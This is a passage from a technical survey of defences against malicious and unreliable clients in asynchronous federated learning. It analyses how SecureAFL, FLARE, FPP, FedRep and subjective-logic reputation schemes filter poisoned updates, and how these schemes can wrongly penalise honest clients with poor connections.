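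3. It accepts the update if this ratio is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the ratios recorded so far.
4. It estimates what every other client would send now, by adjusting each one's last update for the movement of the model since then.
5. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the estimates, together with the new update if that was accepted, and applies the result.

Step 2 uses the model version the client trained on, so lateness alone does not raise the ratio. For the loss $w^2/2$, the ratio is exactly 1 no matter how old the gradient is. An attacker who suddenly reverses an update does raise the ratio, because the update changes a lot without a matching change in the model.

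On CIFAR-10, *SecureAFL* had 23% error without an attack and between 26% and 35% under ten attacks, and no backdoor worked more than 10% of the time. Zeno++ had slightly lower error under the adaptive attack, at 32% compared with 35% for *SecureAFL*. On Fashion-MNIST, *SecureAFL* stayed stable with updates up to 50 versions old, while Kardam approached random guessing under one attack once delays exceeded 20 versions.

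The estimates are rough. Their average error was 81% of the true update's length early in training and 59% near the end, compared with 100% for guessing zero. Even so, removing either the estimates or the filter raised error under the adaptive attack to 90%.

The percentile threshold produces false positives by design. If there are no attackers and the ratios keep roughly the same distribution, the filter rejects about a fifth of honest updates. If 5% of updates are malicious and have the highest ratios, the filter still rejects 20% of all updates, including about 16% of the honest ones. The filter can reject every malicious update and no honest ones only when attackers send a fifth of the updates. The experiments used 20% as the default share of attackers.

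Accuracy would not reveal this problem. When Gao and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 40th percentile, the filter should have rejected about 60% of honest updates, yet error without an attack rose only from 12% to 13%. They did not report how often the filter rejected honest clients, whether late or on time.

The server may also reject the same clients repeatedly, because it pools all clients' ratios. A client whose data give its loss sharper curvature will have a high ratio in every round. The experiments could not show whether slow clients are affected more, since the server assigned delays at random instead of making some clients consistently slow.

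The method suits hospitals better than phones, which often take part only once. The server also stores several past changes for each client. With three per client, as in the experiments, the 45 MB model would take about 135 GB of storage for 1,000 clients.

### Using only the signs

*Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rejects no workers. In its simplest form, FAR-SIGN, the server keeps a running average of each worker's gradient for every parameter. When a worker replies, the server moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of that worker's average, then adds the new gradient to the average.

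A worker can move a parameter by only one fixed step per reply, whatever numbers it sends. An honest gradient that is 2.9 times too long has the same immediate effect as a fresh one. A late gradient with the wrong sign can still move the parameter in the wrong direction, but the running average reduces the influence of any single reply.

In FAR-SIGN, the workers in effect vote on the direction of each parameter's update. The method does not compare a late gradient with either the old model or the current one, so it cannot wrongly exclude an honest straggler, but a minority with unusual data can still be outvoted. The convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that all workers minimise the same loss. It allows stale gradients if long delays are rare enough and a majority of workers are honest.

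Paul and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with 51 workers, 12 of them malicious. Without an attack, FAR-SIGN reached 85% accuracy in 24 seconds, while the fastest buffered method took 417 seconds. The server saved time by not waiting for buffers and by doing less computation per update. The experiments imposed no delays, so they provide little evidence about stragglers.

The basic version also assumes that every worker is equally likely to reply next. Slow connections break this assumption, as do attackers who reply constantly. If four of twenty workers are malicious and reply more than four times as often as the honest ones, they send more than half of all updates. Paul and colleagues suggest weighting each reply by the inverse of its probability. This corrects the imbalance if the probabilities are accurate, but a malicious worker can reply less often to give each of its updates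 more weight, as it can under DFL-AA's correction for lost packets.

### Pretending to be late

When a server discounts late updates, a malicious client gains from being late only if the server also tests those updates less strictly or if the delay itself does the damage.

The loss $w^2/2$ with step size 1.5 is an example of the second case. A client computes a correct gradient and holds it back for one version before sending it. The gradient matches the version it was computed from, so comparing it with that version reveals no problem, but applying it moves $w$ from 1 to 4, or to 2.5 with the discount at $\lambda = 1$. Only a check against the current model would show that the update is now harmful, and that check cannot distinguish the attacker from an honest client whose connection dropped briefly. The server can decline the update in both cases without blaming either client.

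Attackers can also save up updates and release them together. Suppose sixteen honest clients reply on time while four attackers deliver this round's updates along with those from the previous four rounds. The attackers then supply 20 of 36 updates, or 56%. Discounting with $\lambda = 1$ cuts their share of the weight to 36%, still well above the 20% they would have had by replying on time. *Sageflow* offers a simple remedy, although Park and colleagues do not present it as a defence: if the server knows which devices are still working, it can avoid selecting them again, so each client has at most one update outstanding.

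A malicious client can get a larger change past *SecureAFL*'s filter by waiting longer between updates. The filter divides the change between a client's two updates by the distance the model has moved in that time, so if the model has moved ten times as far, the filter permits a change ten times as large. A ceiling on the permitted change would limit this, but honest clients returning from a long absence would sometimes exceed it.

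Attackers may not need to fake a delay, because honest late models already vary enough to hide malicious ones. *PoiSAFL*, presented by Pang, Zhao and colleagues in August 2025, studied semi-asynchronous training, where the server combines a batch of updates without waiting for every client. Honest models in such a batch differ considerably. *PoiSAFL* showed that malicious models could stay within the honest range in performance, prediction entropy and distance from other models, and still damage the shared model. The attack evaded three typical kinds of defence. *Sageflow* relies on two of the same signals, prediction entropy and performance, which it measures by loss.

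Later work has not really answered this result. *SecureAFL* uses each client's own history instead of batches, so differences between clients may make it less easy for an attacker to hide. FAR-SIGN limits the effect of every reply instead of searching for outliers. But neither team tested its method against Pang and colleagues' attack, and Gao and colleagues list *PoiSAFL* among the defences, apparently by mistake.

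## How reputation systems penalise honest clients with poor connections

A server uses reputation scores to decide which clients to invite and how much weight to give them, so its mistakes in scoring a client affect later rounds. Several recent systems also lower the score for lateness or absence, so a client can lose influence without sending a harmful update.

In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for permanently excluding honest clients with temporary network trouble, and say their own method lets such clients return. Yet one of FLARE's three scores falls when a client misses rounds or replies at irregular intervals.

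### How FLARE scores a client

For each selected client, the server compares the new update $\Delta_i$ with $\bar\Delta_i$, a moving average of that client's earlier updates, and adjusts a consistency score:

$$r_1 \leftarrow 0.7\,r_1 + 0.3\,\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta_i).$$

The anomaly score $r_2$ depends on the distance $d$ between the update and the average of the round's updates, with each parameter's deviation divided by its usual spread. It is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and then shrinks as $e^{-0.5(d-2.5)}$. (Summed over millions of parameters, this distance would far exceed 2.5 for every client, so the experiments presumably normalised it.) The temporal score is

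$$r_3 = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,\frac{1}{1+\sigma_{RT}},$$

where $p$ is the client's participation rate over recent rounds and $\sigma_{RT}$ is the variance of its response times. Younesi and colleagues designed it to penalise free-riders, who rarely take part, and clients with erratic network behaviour. They regard both as possible signs of an intermittent attacker.

The client's reputation $R$ is a weighted average of the three scores. In each round, the server gives more weight to scores that vary a lot between clients and that separate previously trusted clients from previously suspicious ones. It also raises the importance of the temporal score by 20% late in training and doubles it if the history suggests an attacker who alternates between good and bad behaviour. The importance values are usually small, so the softmax function that converts them into weights gives each score a weight close to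 a third.

Finally, the server compares $R$ with a threshold,

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4\,\text{conv} - 0.5\,\text{anom},$$

where conv measures how stable the model has become and anom is the share of selected clients that look suspicious. A client with $R \ge \Theta$ gets full weight. Between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$, it gets a weight of $R/\Theta$, which the paper calls soft exclusion. Below $\Theta/2$, the server leaves its update out.

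### What a poor connection costs

An honest client that answers half of its invitations and whose response times have a variance of 4 gets a temporal score of $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3/5 = 0.41$. An attacker with a perfect connection gets 1.0. The table shows how this affects reputation if the three scores have equal weight.

| Client | Consistency | Anomaly | Temporal | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
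| Honest, poor connection | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Attacker, perfect connection | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Honest, unusual data, poor connection | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Honest, unusual data, perfect connection | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The attacker in the second row sends updates well outside the normal range but still scores the same as the honest client. The comparison may even make FLARE look better than it is, because an attacker who pushes the model in the same direction every round would have a consistency score close to 1.

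With equal weights, the temporal score can lower a reputation by at most a third, so a bad connection alone does not exclude anyone. It can still get a client excluded if that client already looks unusual. If conv reaches 1 late in training and no client looks suspicious, the threshold is 0.9 and the server excludes everyone below 0.45. The server then excludes the client with unusual data and a poor connection, while the one with the same data and a perfect connection keeps two-thirds of its weight.

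Absence can also lower the consistency score. If a client rarely takes part, the server compares its new update with updates computed on much older models, and the old and new updates often point in different directions.

The rule for setting weights adds to the problem. If several clients with poor connections fall into the suspicious group, the temporal score separates that group from the others very well. The server therefore gives the temporal score more weight, even if the group contains no attackers.

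Before anyone uses the formula, its time unit and the meaning of $p$ also need to be settled. Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds turns a variance of 4 into 4 million, which lowers the example's temporal score to 0.35. Measuring it in minutes turns the variance into about 0.001, which raises the score to 0.65. The meaning of $p$ matters even more. FLARE's experiments selected ten of 100 clients per round, so an average client could take part in only 10% of all rounds. If $p$ counts all rounds, such a client scores 0.37 even with a perfect connection. The example above assumes that $p$ counts only the rounds to which the server invited the client.

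### The break-even flag rate

FLARE also has a rule for changing reputations between rounds. A client gains 0.05 after good behaviour and loses 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, within limits of 0 and 1. If the server flags a client in a fraction $q$ of its rounds, the average change per round is

$$0.05(1-q) - 0.15q = 0.05 - 0.20q,$$

which is zero at $q = 25\%$. Each flag takes three clean rounds to repair, and a client that the server flags in more than a quarter of its rounds drifts towards zero.

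| Share of rounds flagged | Average change per round | Rounds to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.03 | Rises instead |
| 20% | +0.01 | Rises instead |
| 25% | 0 | No trend |
| 30% | −0.01 | About 25 |
| 40% | −0.03 | About 8 |
| 50% | −0.05 | 5 |

These are rounds in which the client takes part. FLARE's experiments ran for 200 rounds, and the average client took part in about 20. The reputation of a client flagged 30% of the time would have fallen only from 0.5 to about 0.3 by the end, so a simulation of that length could be too short to show a slow decline.

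Under this rule, a client that attacks in one round out of five gains reputation on average, even if the server catches every attack. The adaptive attackers in FLARE's tests attacked 30% of the time, just above the rate at which reputation gains and losses balance.

A detector can have a low average false-positive rate and still flag some honest clients more often than the break-even rate. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) simulates reputations by applying each defence's false-positive rate equally to all honest participants, and finds that their scores fluctuate only within limits set by that rate. But connection problems affect some clients more than others. Suppose a server flags 90 honest clients in 2% of their rounds and ten others, all with poor connections, in 40%. The average is 5.8%, which looks safe, but under FLARE's rule the reputations of all ten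 drift towards zero.

### How a low score can become permanent

The algorithm printed in the FLARE paper differs from the rule just described. At the end of each round, it updates the reputation of every client, including those that did nothing new because the server did not select them. Clients with a reputation of at least $\Theta/2$ gain 0.05, and all others lose 0.15.

The honest client that scored 0.40 in the table would therefore drop to 0.25 by the end of the round, to 0.10 a round later and then to zero. It can recover only if the server selects it again, because the algorithm recalculates the three scores only for selected clients. But the server selects clients based on reputation, and in the experiments it chose from those that met the reputation threshold.

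A falling threshold would rarely give a client with zero reputation the promised chance to recover. With the published settings, the client's reputation starts rising again only if $\Theta$ drops to zero, which requires every selected client to look suspicious while conv is also zero.

The same flaw benefits clients above the cut-off. An attacker at 0.5 rises to 1.0 after ten rounds without doing anything, as long as it stays above half the threshold. If the server then selects it, the algorithm replaces its accumulated reputation with a new average of the three scores. The slow recovery that should hold back an attacker therefore applies mostly to clients that are not taking part.

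The released code may behave differently from the printed algorithm. The paper also plots a noisy but honest client whose reputation dips and then recovers, so the lockout is presumably unintended. Changing reputations only for clients that took part would stop the automatic decline, but a client that is never invited would still be unable to raise its reputation.

### What FLARE's experiments tested

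FLARE protected the model well against simple attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.2% when 5% of clients sent random noise and 85.1% when 30% did. Younesi and colleagues also tested FLARE with one component removed at a time. Removing the temporal score lowered accuracy by 2.75 points on average, the second-smallest drop among nine components. Removing soft exclusion lowered it the most, by 8.38 points.

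The temporal score made a larger difference against some other attacks. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients. In ALIE, colluding attackers estimate how honest updates vary and keep their own updates within that range. In statistical mimicry, each attacker blends an honest update with a small drift that it repeats every round.

| Attack | Full FLARE | Without temporal score | Difference |
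|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 87.5% | 85.4% | 2.1 |
| Random noise | 88.6% | 85.0% | 3.6 |
| Enlarged updates | 89.4% | 83.9% | 5.5 |
| Adaptive | 87.0% | 81.4% | 5.6 |
| ALIE | 29.3% | 20.6% | 8.7 |
| Statistical mimicry | 71.5% | 60.1% | 11.4 |

It is unclear why participation and response times would help so much. The adaptive attackers alternate between honest and harmful updates, but they can send an update every time, so they need not participate less than honest clients. The paper does not report either group's response times. Removing the privacy noise also lowered accuracy, by 1.77 points on average, although less noise would normally help, so some of these differences may have other causes. The component tests all included attackers, so they do not show how much the temporal score lowers accuracy when every client is honest.

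The evidence on detection is also unclear. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that the server flags. But it gives an F1 score of 0.958 for a test on MNIST with no attackers to detect. For ALIE and statistical mimicry, the F1 scores almost exactly match the model's accuracy, such as 0.293 and 29.3% for ALIE on CIFAR-10, so these scores may measure how well the model classifies images. Either way, FLARE did badly against ALIE on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where accuracy was 22.6%.

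The experiments did not include honest clients on faulty links. The 100 clients ran as parallel processes, and the paper describes no lost packets, disconnections or slow uploads. It lists stragglers and communication constraints as future work. The experiments did include honest clients with unusual data, and FLARE's accuracy remained the highest or close to it as the data became more uneven. The paper credits this to a consistency score that measures how an update affects the model's performance, but the printed formula only compares the update with the client's earlier ones.

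### Penalties for other clients' mistakes

A client can also lose reputation because of other clients in its round. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) presents FPP, which is designed for secure aggregation, so the server judges whole rounds instead of individual updates. In the paper's main experiments, nine clients test the current model on their own data and report the loss, and the six with the highest losses then train. If the average reported loss rises to more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores that model and multiplies the reputations of all six clients that trained in the failed round by 0.85. After a successful round, it multiplies the reputations of the clients that trained by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.

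A bad round multiplies a client's reputation by 0.85 and a good round multiplies it by 1.2, so one good round fully repairs one bad round ($0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$). An honest client's reputation therefore declines in the long run only if more than about 53% of its rounds fail. With one attacker among twelve clients and random selection, an honest client shares 45% of its rounds with the attacker, which is below that limit. With two attackers, it shares 73% of its rounds with at least one of them. Honest clients' reputations would then also fall at first, though more slowly than the attackers', and could recover once the server began to avoid the attackers.

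In the tests with one attacker among twelve clients, the attacker's reputation settled around 0.05 and honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above. Assumpcao and Villas did not run tests with several attackers or failing connections. As printed, FPP penalises every client selected for a failed round, so a client that disconnected before uploading would be penalised for a model to which it contributed nothing.

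A client can also manipulate the test of each round by reporting a false loss. If the last approved loss was 1.0 and eight clients honestly report 1.0 again, a ninth can report 4.0 and raise the average to 1.33. The server then rejects a good model and penalises the six clients that trained it.

### Delay and silence as evidence of dishonesty

Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025), in *MURIM*, use delay to check whether clients tell the truth about their hardware. Each client reports its computing resources, from which the server predicts a response time:

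$$L_{\text{exp}} = \frac{\text{computing work}}{\text{reported resources}} + \text{fixed overhead}.$$

If a client's response takes much longer than expected, the server concludes that the client misreported its resources. Suppose training should take 20 seconds and overhead 5, but a poor connection adds 60. The response arrives after 85 seconds instead of 25. The server subtracts the 5 seconds of overhead, attributes the remaining 80 to training, and infers that the client has only a quarter of the resources it claimed.

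The client's reliability for that round is the product of two probabilities, one for honest resource reports and one for honest use of the agreed privacy noise. A mismatch this large sets the first probability to zero, so the client's reliability is zero whatever the second is. MURIM's reward formula also includes a term proportional to $1/L$, where $L$ is the measured response time, and here that term falls by 71%.

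MURIM's results include the number of honest clients removed, which few of these papers report. Ten of the 100 clients were liars. With similar data across clients, the server removed every liar and no honest clients at any threshold. With dissimilar data from ADULT, a table of census records, a threshold of 0.20 removed all the liars and an average of 5.1 honest clients. Raising the threshold to 0.30 increased that average to 10.0, or 11% of honest clients. The reported tests varied the data, the number of clients and the share of liars, but not the quality of honest clients' connections.

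RepuNet is a reputation system for peer-to-peer federations, which Younesi and colleagues compare with FLARE. It treats deliberate delay as an attack, alongside poisoning and flooding the network with messages. It uses latency as one of its signals and gradually reduces the influence of neighbours that behave badly. But latency depends on the connection between two peers, so the same honest client may look worse to a distant neighbour than to a nearby one. Latency also does not show whether a delay was deliberate.

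It can also be unclear why a client has not replied. In *FedChallenger* (Moyeen, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), the server asks each device for details such as its processor speed, the size of its data folder and hashes of randomly chosen data points. The server compares the replies with answers it collected earlier. It multiplies the client's trust by a fixed factor for a matching answer and divides it by the same factor for a mismatch. If there is a mismatch in the first round, the server immediately removes the client and blocks further contact.

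The published algorithm has no separate rule for an answer that never arrives. If an implementation counts missing answers as wrong, a client that loses 10% of its replies and doesn't resend them has a 41% chance of being removed in the first round if it is asked five questions. The risk is lower in later rounds, because one correct answer cancels one wrong answer.

| System | What counts against the client | Penalty | Repair | Break-even rate |
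|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Suspicious behaviour | −0.15 | +0.05 | 25% of rounds |
| FPP | Taking part in a failed round | ×0.85 | ×1.2 | 53% of rounds |
| FedChallenger, after the first round | Wrong answer | Division by the trust factor | Multiplication by the trust factor | 50% of answers |

### From a low score to fewer invitations

The break-even rates no longer apply once the server invites a client less often because of its low score, since the client then has fewer chances to raise that score.

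*A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (2025) makes this loop explicit. The method, FedRep, targets "pseudo-honest" clients that save effort without attacking the model. It evaluates each client by

$$0.5\,(\text{alignment}) + 0.3\,(\text{participation}) + 0.2\,(\text{consistency}),$$

then makes the new reputation 90% of the old one plus 10% of this result. Alignment is the update's cosine similarity with the combined update, and consistency concerns how steady the client's update lengths are. Participation is the share of recent rounds in which the client belonged to the selected set.

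That definition makes a client's participation score depend partly on how often the server invites it. If a client's reputation falls below a threshold, the server invites it less often. Its participation score then falls, even if it answers every invitation, and this lowers its reputation further.

The experiments probably used a different measure of participation from the one in the printed formula. The server selected 10% of clients at random in each round, so under that formula even a perfect client would average only about 0.73, yet honest clients reportedly stayed above 0.85. Measuring the share of invitations each client answered would fit those scores better, and the server's choices would no longer affect the score. A client that answered half its invitations would still end up 0.15 below an otherwise identical client that answered all of them.

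FedRep's tests simulated strategic clients that randomly skipped half of the rounds. An honest client whose connection fails half the time produces the same record. The paper also mentions hospitals that drop out "citing technical issues" while still benefiting from the model, but it has no test for whether those issues are real.

Some systems count a bad connection twice when they choose clients, once as latency and again through reputation. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) ranks candidates with weights of 0.4 for hardware, 0.2 for spare capacity, 0.1 for low latency and 0.3 for reputation. Suppose a client's latency, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 worse than a rival's and its reputation is 0.4 lower. It loses 0.08 for latency and 0.12 for reputation, and the total of 0.2 is what it would lose if its machine were fully busy and the rival's were idle. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* says the reputation weight keeps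 "unreliable nodes" from submitting poisoned updates, which treats unreliability and poisoning as the same problem.

Newcomers face a similar barrier. *MultiRepFL*, a master's thesis from 2026, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, where only participants with high reputations keep getting selected, and adds a queue that gives newcomers a chance to be selected. In FedRep's tests, new honest clients that started with a fixed score had less than half the normal weight at first and needed more than 40 rounds to catch up with established clients. Basing their initial score on their first five rounds cut this to 20 rounds. An honest client that returns from a long outage with a low score has to catch up in the same way.

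### What the model loses

The effect on the model depends on which clients the system excludes. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are in a region with poor networks, and their data differ from everyone else's. If the exclusion loop removes 15 of them, the region's share of the remaining clients falls from 20% to 5.9%. The server has then selected against these users and their data, as it would with a minimum-bandwidth rule.

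The operator may not notice. Suppose the finished model is right 90% of the time for the other 80 clients and 60% of the time in this region. Its accuracy is 84% across all 100 clients, but 88.2% across the 85 that remain. FPP is particularly prone to this error because clients with low reputations are also less likely to receive the model for testing, so their high losses gradually disappear from the average the server uses to judge each round.

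Reweighting the remaining updates cannot fully correct this. MURIM, for instance, gives extra weight to updates that point in unusual directions, so that a large group of similar clients does not dominate. But if the server has removed all of a region's clients for slow responses, it has no updates from that region to boost.

### The case for penalising absence

Ignoring absence altogether would also cause problems, because a self-interested client may skip rounds to save electricity, battery life and mobile data, and still receive the finished model. In FedRep's tests, removing the participation score lowered accuracy by 4.2%. But doubling that score's weight to 0.6 also reduced accuracy, because lazy clients could earn a good reputation just by turning up. For the tasks that free-riders tried to exploit, *MultiRepFL* reduced their selection rate from 75.5% to 26.5%.

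Penalties can deter free-riders because free-riders can choose whether to cheat. The game-theoretic argument for FedRep compares the effort a client saves by cheating with the future rewards it loses, and concludes that a client does better by working honestly if the rewards are high enough. A client in an area with poor coverage can lose the same rewards, but it cannot improve its connection in response.

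Intermittent attackers are a stronger reason to be cautious about clients that come and go. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes simulated attackers that regained some reputation around rounds 40 to 50 by temporarily sending honest updates. Because the system keeps 90% of the old reputation score each round, a client at 0.3 needs about 15 perfect rounds to get back above 0.85. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) argues that slow recovery also discourages attackers from abandoning a bad identity and starting again under a new one.

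Slow recovery is harder on honest clients that take part rarely. A client that the server selects once every ten rounds needs 150 rounds of training to complete fifteen perfect ones. Servers also reject good updates fairly often. In the co-utility system, about 20% of the updates that the server discarded were good, even after reputations had settled.

Harmful updates also exposed the intermittent attackers in these tests, and a server can penalise such updates without penalising absence. An attacker that sends nothing in a round does not directly alter the model, but it can waste the round if the server or a cryptographic protocol is waiting for it.

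Wasted rounds are a good reason to plan around unreliable clients. To receive 15 updates on average, a server has to invite about 17 clients if each delivers 90% of the time, but 30 if each delivers half the time. The server can save time and traffic by inviting clients with better connections more often, but the model then sees a somewhat narrower range of data.

That argument applies to invitations, but FLARE and FedRep also use reputation to weight updates that have already arrived. By then the server has spent the time and the client has used the data. Reducing the weight of a complete update because the client missed earlier rounds saves neither, and it further reduces the influence of a client that already contributes less often.

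## Building a reputation system that separates unreliability from malice

A server can keep two scores for each client. The availability score records whether and when updates arrive, and the server uses it only to decide whom to invite, how long to wait and when to try again. The integrity score records how the client's complete, authenticated updates did in the poisoning tests, and the server uses it to decide how much weight to give the client and whether to exclude it. A failed delivery affects only the availability score.

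| What the server receives | Availability score | Integrity score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only some chunks | Falls | No change |
| A complete update with no valid signature | Falls | No change, since anyone could have sent it |
| A complete update after the deadline | Falls slightly | Changes only after a test that allows for staleness |
| A complete, authenticated update that passes the tests | Rises | Rises |
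| A complete, authenticated update that fails the tests | Rises | Falls |
| Two conflicting signed commitments | No change | No change until the operator has investigated |

If the server also uses partial updates, a client can evade the rule by always withholding one chunk. It never completes an update, so its integrity score never changes, but its other chunks still reach the model. The server can prevent this by using partial updates only from clients whose complete updates have passed the tests before.

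### Recording a lost update as uncertainty

Many systems still need a single number for trust, and subjective logic is one way to compute it without treating missing evidence as bad evidence. Jøsang introduced the framework in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. It expresses a judgement, such as whether a client is honest, as an "opinion" with three parts that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. A fourth number, the base rate $a$, is the probability of honesty in the absence of evidence. The overall probability that the client is honest is $b + au$. In an example from Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2016), belief of 0.4, disbelief of 0.2, uncertainty of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9 give a probability of 0.76.

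Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, applied this to federated learning. They set $u$ to the probability that a data packet fails to get through, and divide the rest between belief and disbelief according to the client's record:

$$b = (1-u)\,\frac{\text{good}}{\text{good}+\text{bad}}, \qquad d = (1-u)\,\frac{\text{bad}}{\text{good}+\text{bad}}, \qquad \text{reputation} = b + a\,u .$$

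(They write $\gamma$ for $a$ and describe it as a constant that sets how much uncertainty affects reputation.)

Suppose a server selects two clients 17 times each. Client A has a poor connection and delivers ten updates, nine of them good. Client B delivers all 17, but only nine are good. If the server counts failed deliveries as bad behaviour, both clients score 9/17, or 0.53. The next table uses the share of failed deliveries as $u$ and sets $a = 0.5$.

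| Client | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |

Clients A and B have the same belief value because each delivered nine good updates. A has a higher reputation score because its seven lost updates count as uncertainty, while B's eight bad updates count as disbelief.

The example uses failed updates, whereas Kang and colleagues measure failed packets. Over TCP, a client that loses 20% of its packets may still deliver every update. Setting $u = 0.2$ for that packet loss, with $a = 0.5$, would cap the client's reputation at 0.9 even if every update were good, so an operator should count failed updates instead.

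### What the base rate does

When $u$ is the share of failed deliveries, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{reputation} = \frac{\text{good} + a \cdot \text{missing}}{\text{times selected}},$$

so each missing update counts as a fraction $a$ of a good one. With $a = 0$, a missing update is as harmful as a bad one, and client A is back at 0.53. With $a = 0.9$, A scores 0.90, the same as the share of its delivered updates that were good. With $a = 1$, A scores 0.94 and could raise its reputation further by losing more updates.

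Connection quality affects trust for any fixed value of $a$, because failed deliveries pull every client's score towards $a$, lowering good scores and raising bad ones. With $a = 0.5$, an honest client that loses 40% of its updates cannot score above 0.8, however long it behaves well. An attacker that sends only bad updates can raise its score from 0 to 0.2 by losing the same share.

Jøsang's standard version avoids this because its uncertainty depends on how many observations there are, not on how many deliveries failed. With a prior weight $W$, usually 2, the uncertainty is $W/(\text{good}+\text{bad}+W)$ and the score becomes

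$$I = \frac{\text{good} + W a}{\text{good} + \text{bad} + W} .$$

This formula does not include missing updates, so it can serve as the integrity score. Client A gets 0.83 and client B gets 0.53. If A goes on to deliver 100 updates, 90 of them good, its score rises to 0.89. Under Kang and colleagues' formula, A's score would stay at 0.74 while its connection kept failing at the same rate.

To compare the scoring rules, suppose a server invites each of four clients 40 times. Unreliable clients deliver half their updates. The poisoning tests pass 95% of complete updates from honest clients and 20% of those from attackers.

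| Client | Failures count as bad | Failures count as uncertainty, $a = 0.5$ | Integrity score, $a = 0.5$ | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, reliable | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Honest, unreliable | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 50% |
| Attacker, reliable | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 100% |
| Attacker, unreliable | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 50% |

Only the integrity score puts the two honest clients close together and well above both attackers. Counting failures as uncertainty helps the unreliable honest client, but it helps the unreliable attacker just as much. The integrity score still depends on the poisoning tests, and if they often fail honest updates trained on unusual data, the clients who sent those updates will also score low.

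In the integrity formula, $a$ is a newcomer's starting trust. An operator who believes that 95% of clients are honest might set it to 0.95. That would be accurate for the current clients, but attackers who know the setting can exploit it by creating new identities. The score of a phone that takes part only once depends almost entirely on $a$, but the choice matters less as evidence accumulates. After ten good updates and no bad ones, a client scores 0.99 with $a = 0.95$, 0.92 with $a = 0.5$ and 0.85 with $a = 0.1$.

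### What Kang and colleagues tested

Kang and colleagues' full method also weights recent interactions more heavily and gives a higher reputation to clients that interact with the server more often than average. The second adjustment makes the trust score depend on availability again, because a client that is often offline has fewer interactions.

Their simulation trained a digit classifier with ten clients. Two had altered labels, four were well behaved and four were "unreliable". Packet failure rates ranged from 0% to 40%, and every client started with a reputation of 0.5. The unreliable clients held examples of only some of the ten digits, so they were honest clients with non-IID data rather than clients with poor connections. When the system's checks caught updates from the unreliable clients or those with altered labels, it recorded them as negative interactions, and it aimed to remove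 both groups.

In another test, a client behaved well for six tasks and then trained on bad data 80% of the time. Its reputation initially fell faster than it did under two simpler schemes. Raising the reputation threshold improved the model's accuracy, and above a threshold of 0.45 all three schemes did equally well. Kang and colleagues warn that one of the simpler schemes could wrongly penalise good clients for occasional mistakes. However, they do not report how many honest clients any scheme removed, or how reputation changed with packet loss. The formula treats unreliable links separately from bad behaviour, but these experiments do not show whether it can tell them apart in practice.

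### Sorting clients into stragglers, dropouts and adversaries

Cheriguene, Jaafar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Participation in UAV-Enabled Federated Edge Learning on Non-IID Data*, come closer to keeping two separate records. Their clients are drones (UAVs), and the server filters them in three steps:

1. It estimates each drone's training time from its processor speed and amount of data, and removes unusually slow drones. The cut-off is the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the gap between the quartiles. If the middle half of the drones need between 10 and 20 seconds, the cut-off is 35 seconds.
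2. It keeps a reliability score for the rest. A drone gains a point for an update that meets the deadline, gets nothing if it fails to respond or disconnects, and otherwise loses a point. The server prefers drones with at least −5 points and resets a score to zero when it reaches 10, so that it does not keep choosing the same ones.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between each pair of updates and sorts the updates into clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that also identifies isolated points. The server combines only the largest cluster.

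The reliability score does not reflect the content of updates, and the cluster test keeps no record of past rounds. The server therefore cannot label a drone malicious because of a poor connection. If the cluster test rejects an update because the drone's data is unusual, the drone loses only that round's update.

As printed, the scoring formula deducts a point for a late update but nothing for a disconnection, so a slow drone scores better by disconnecting than by finishing late. The formula contradicts the accompanying text, which says that dropouts lose points. A drone that finishes on time in 40% of rounds and late in 60% loses 0.2 points per round on average and falls below −5 after about 30 rounds. It then gets another chance only if the server runs short of better candidates.

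Cheriguene and colleagues tested their method with 50 drones over 200 rounds. Without attackers, it reached 96% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 90% for random selection. On CIFAR-10, it reached 57.5% and random selection reached 45.0%. When up to a third of the drones sent random noise, accuracy usually fell by less than 1% on MNIST and less than 10% on CIFAR-10. K-means, which they forced to sort every round's updates into two groups, removed more honest drones and missed more attackers than DBSCAN did.

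The third step depends on most of the selected drones being honest. The server selected at least five per round. If it chose exactly five at random and a third of the 50 were attackers, they would outnumber the honest drones in about a fifth of rounds and could then form the largest cluster. The tests also provide little evidence about poor connections, because sending an update took only 20 to 200 milliseconds.

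### Reducing a client's weight for a limited time

The server can also lower a suspicious client's weight without excluding it. *FL-LTD*, which Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, present, does this with a counter. Each client reports its training loss $\ell_t$, and the server computes the relative change since the previous round:

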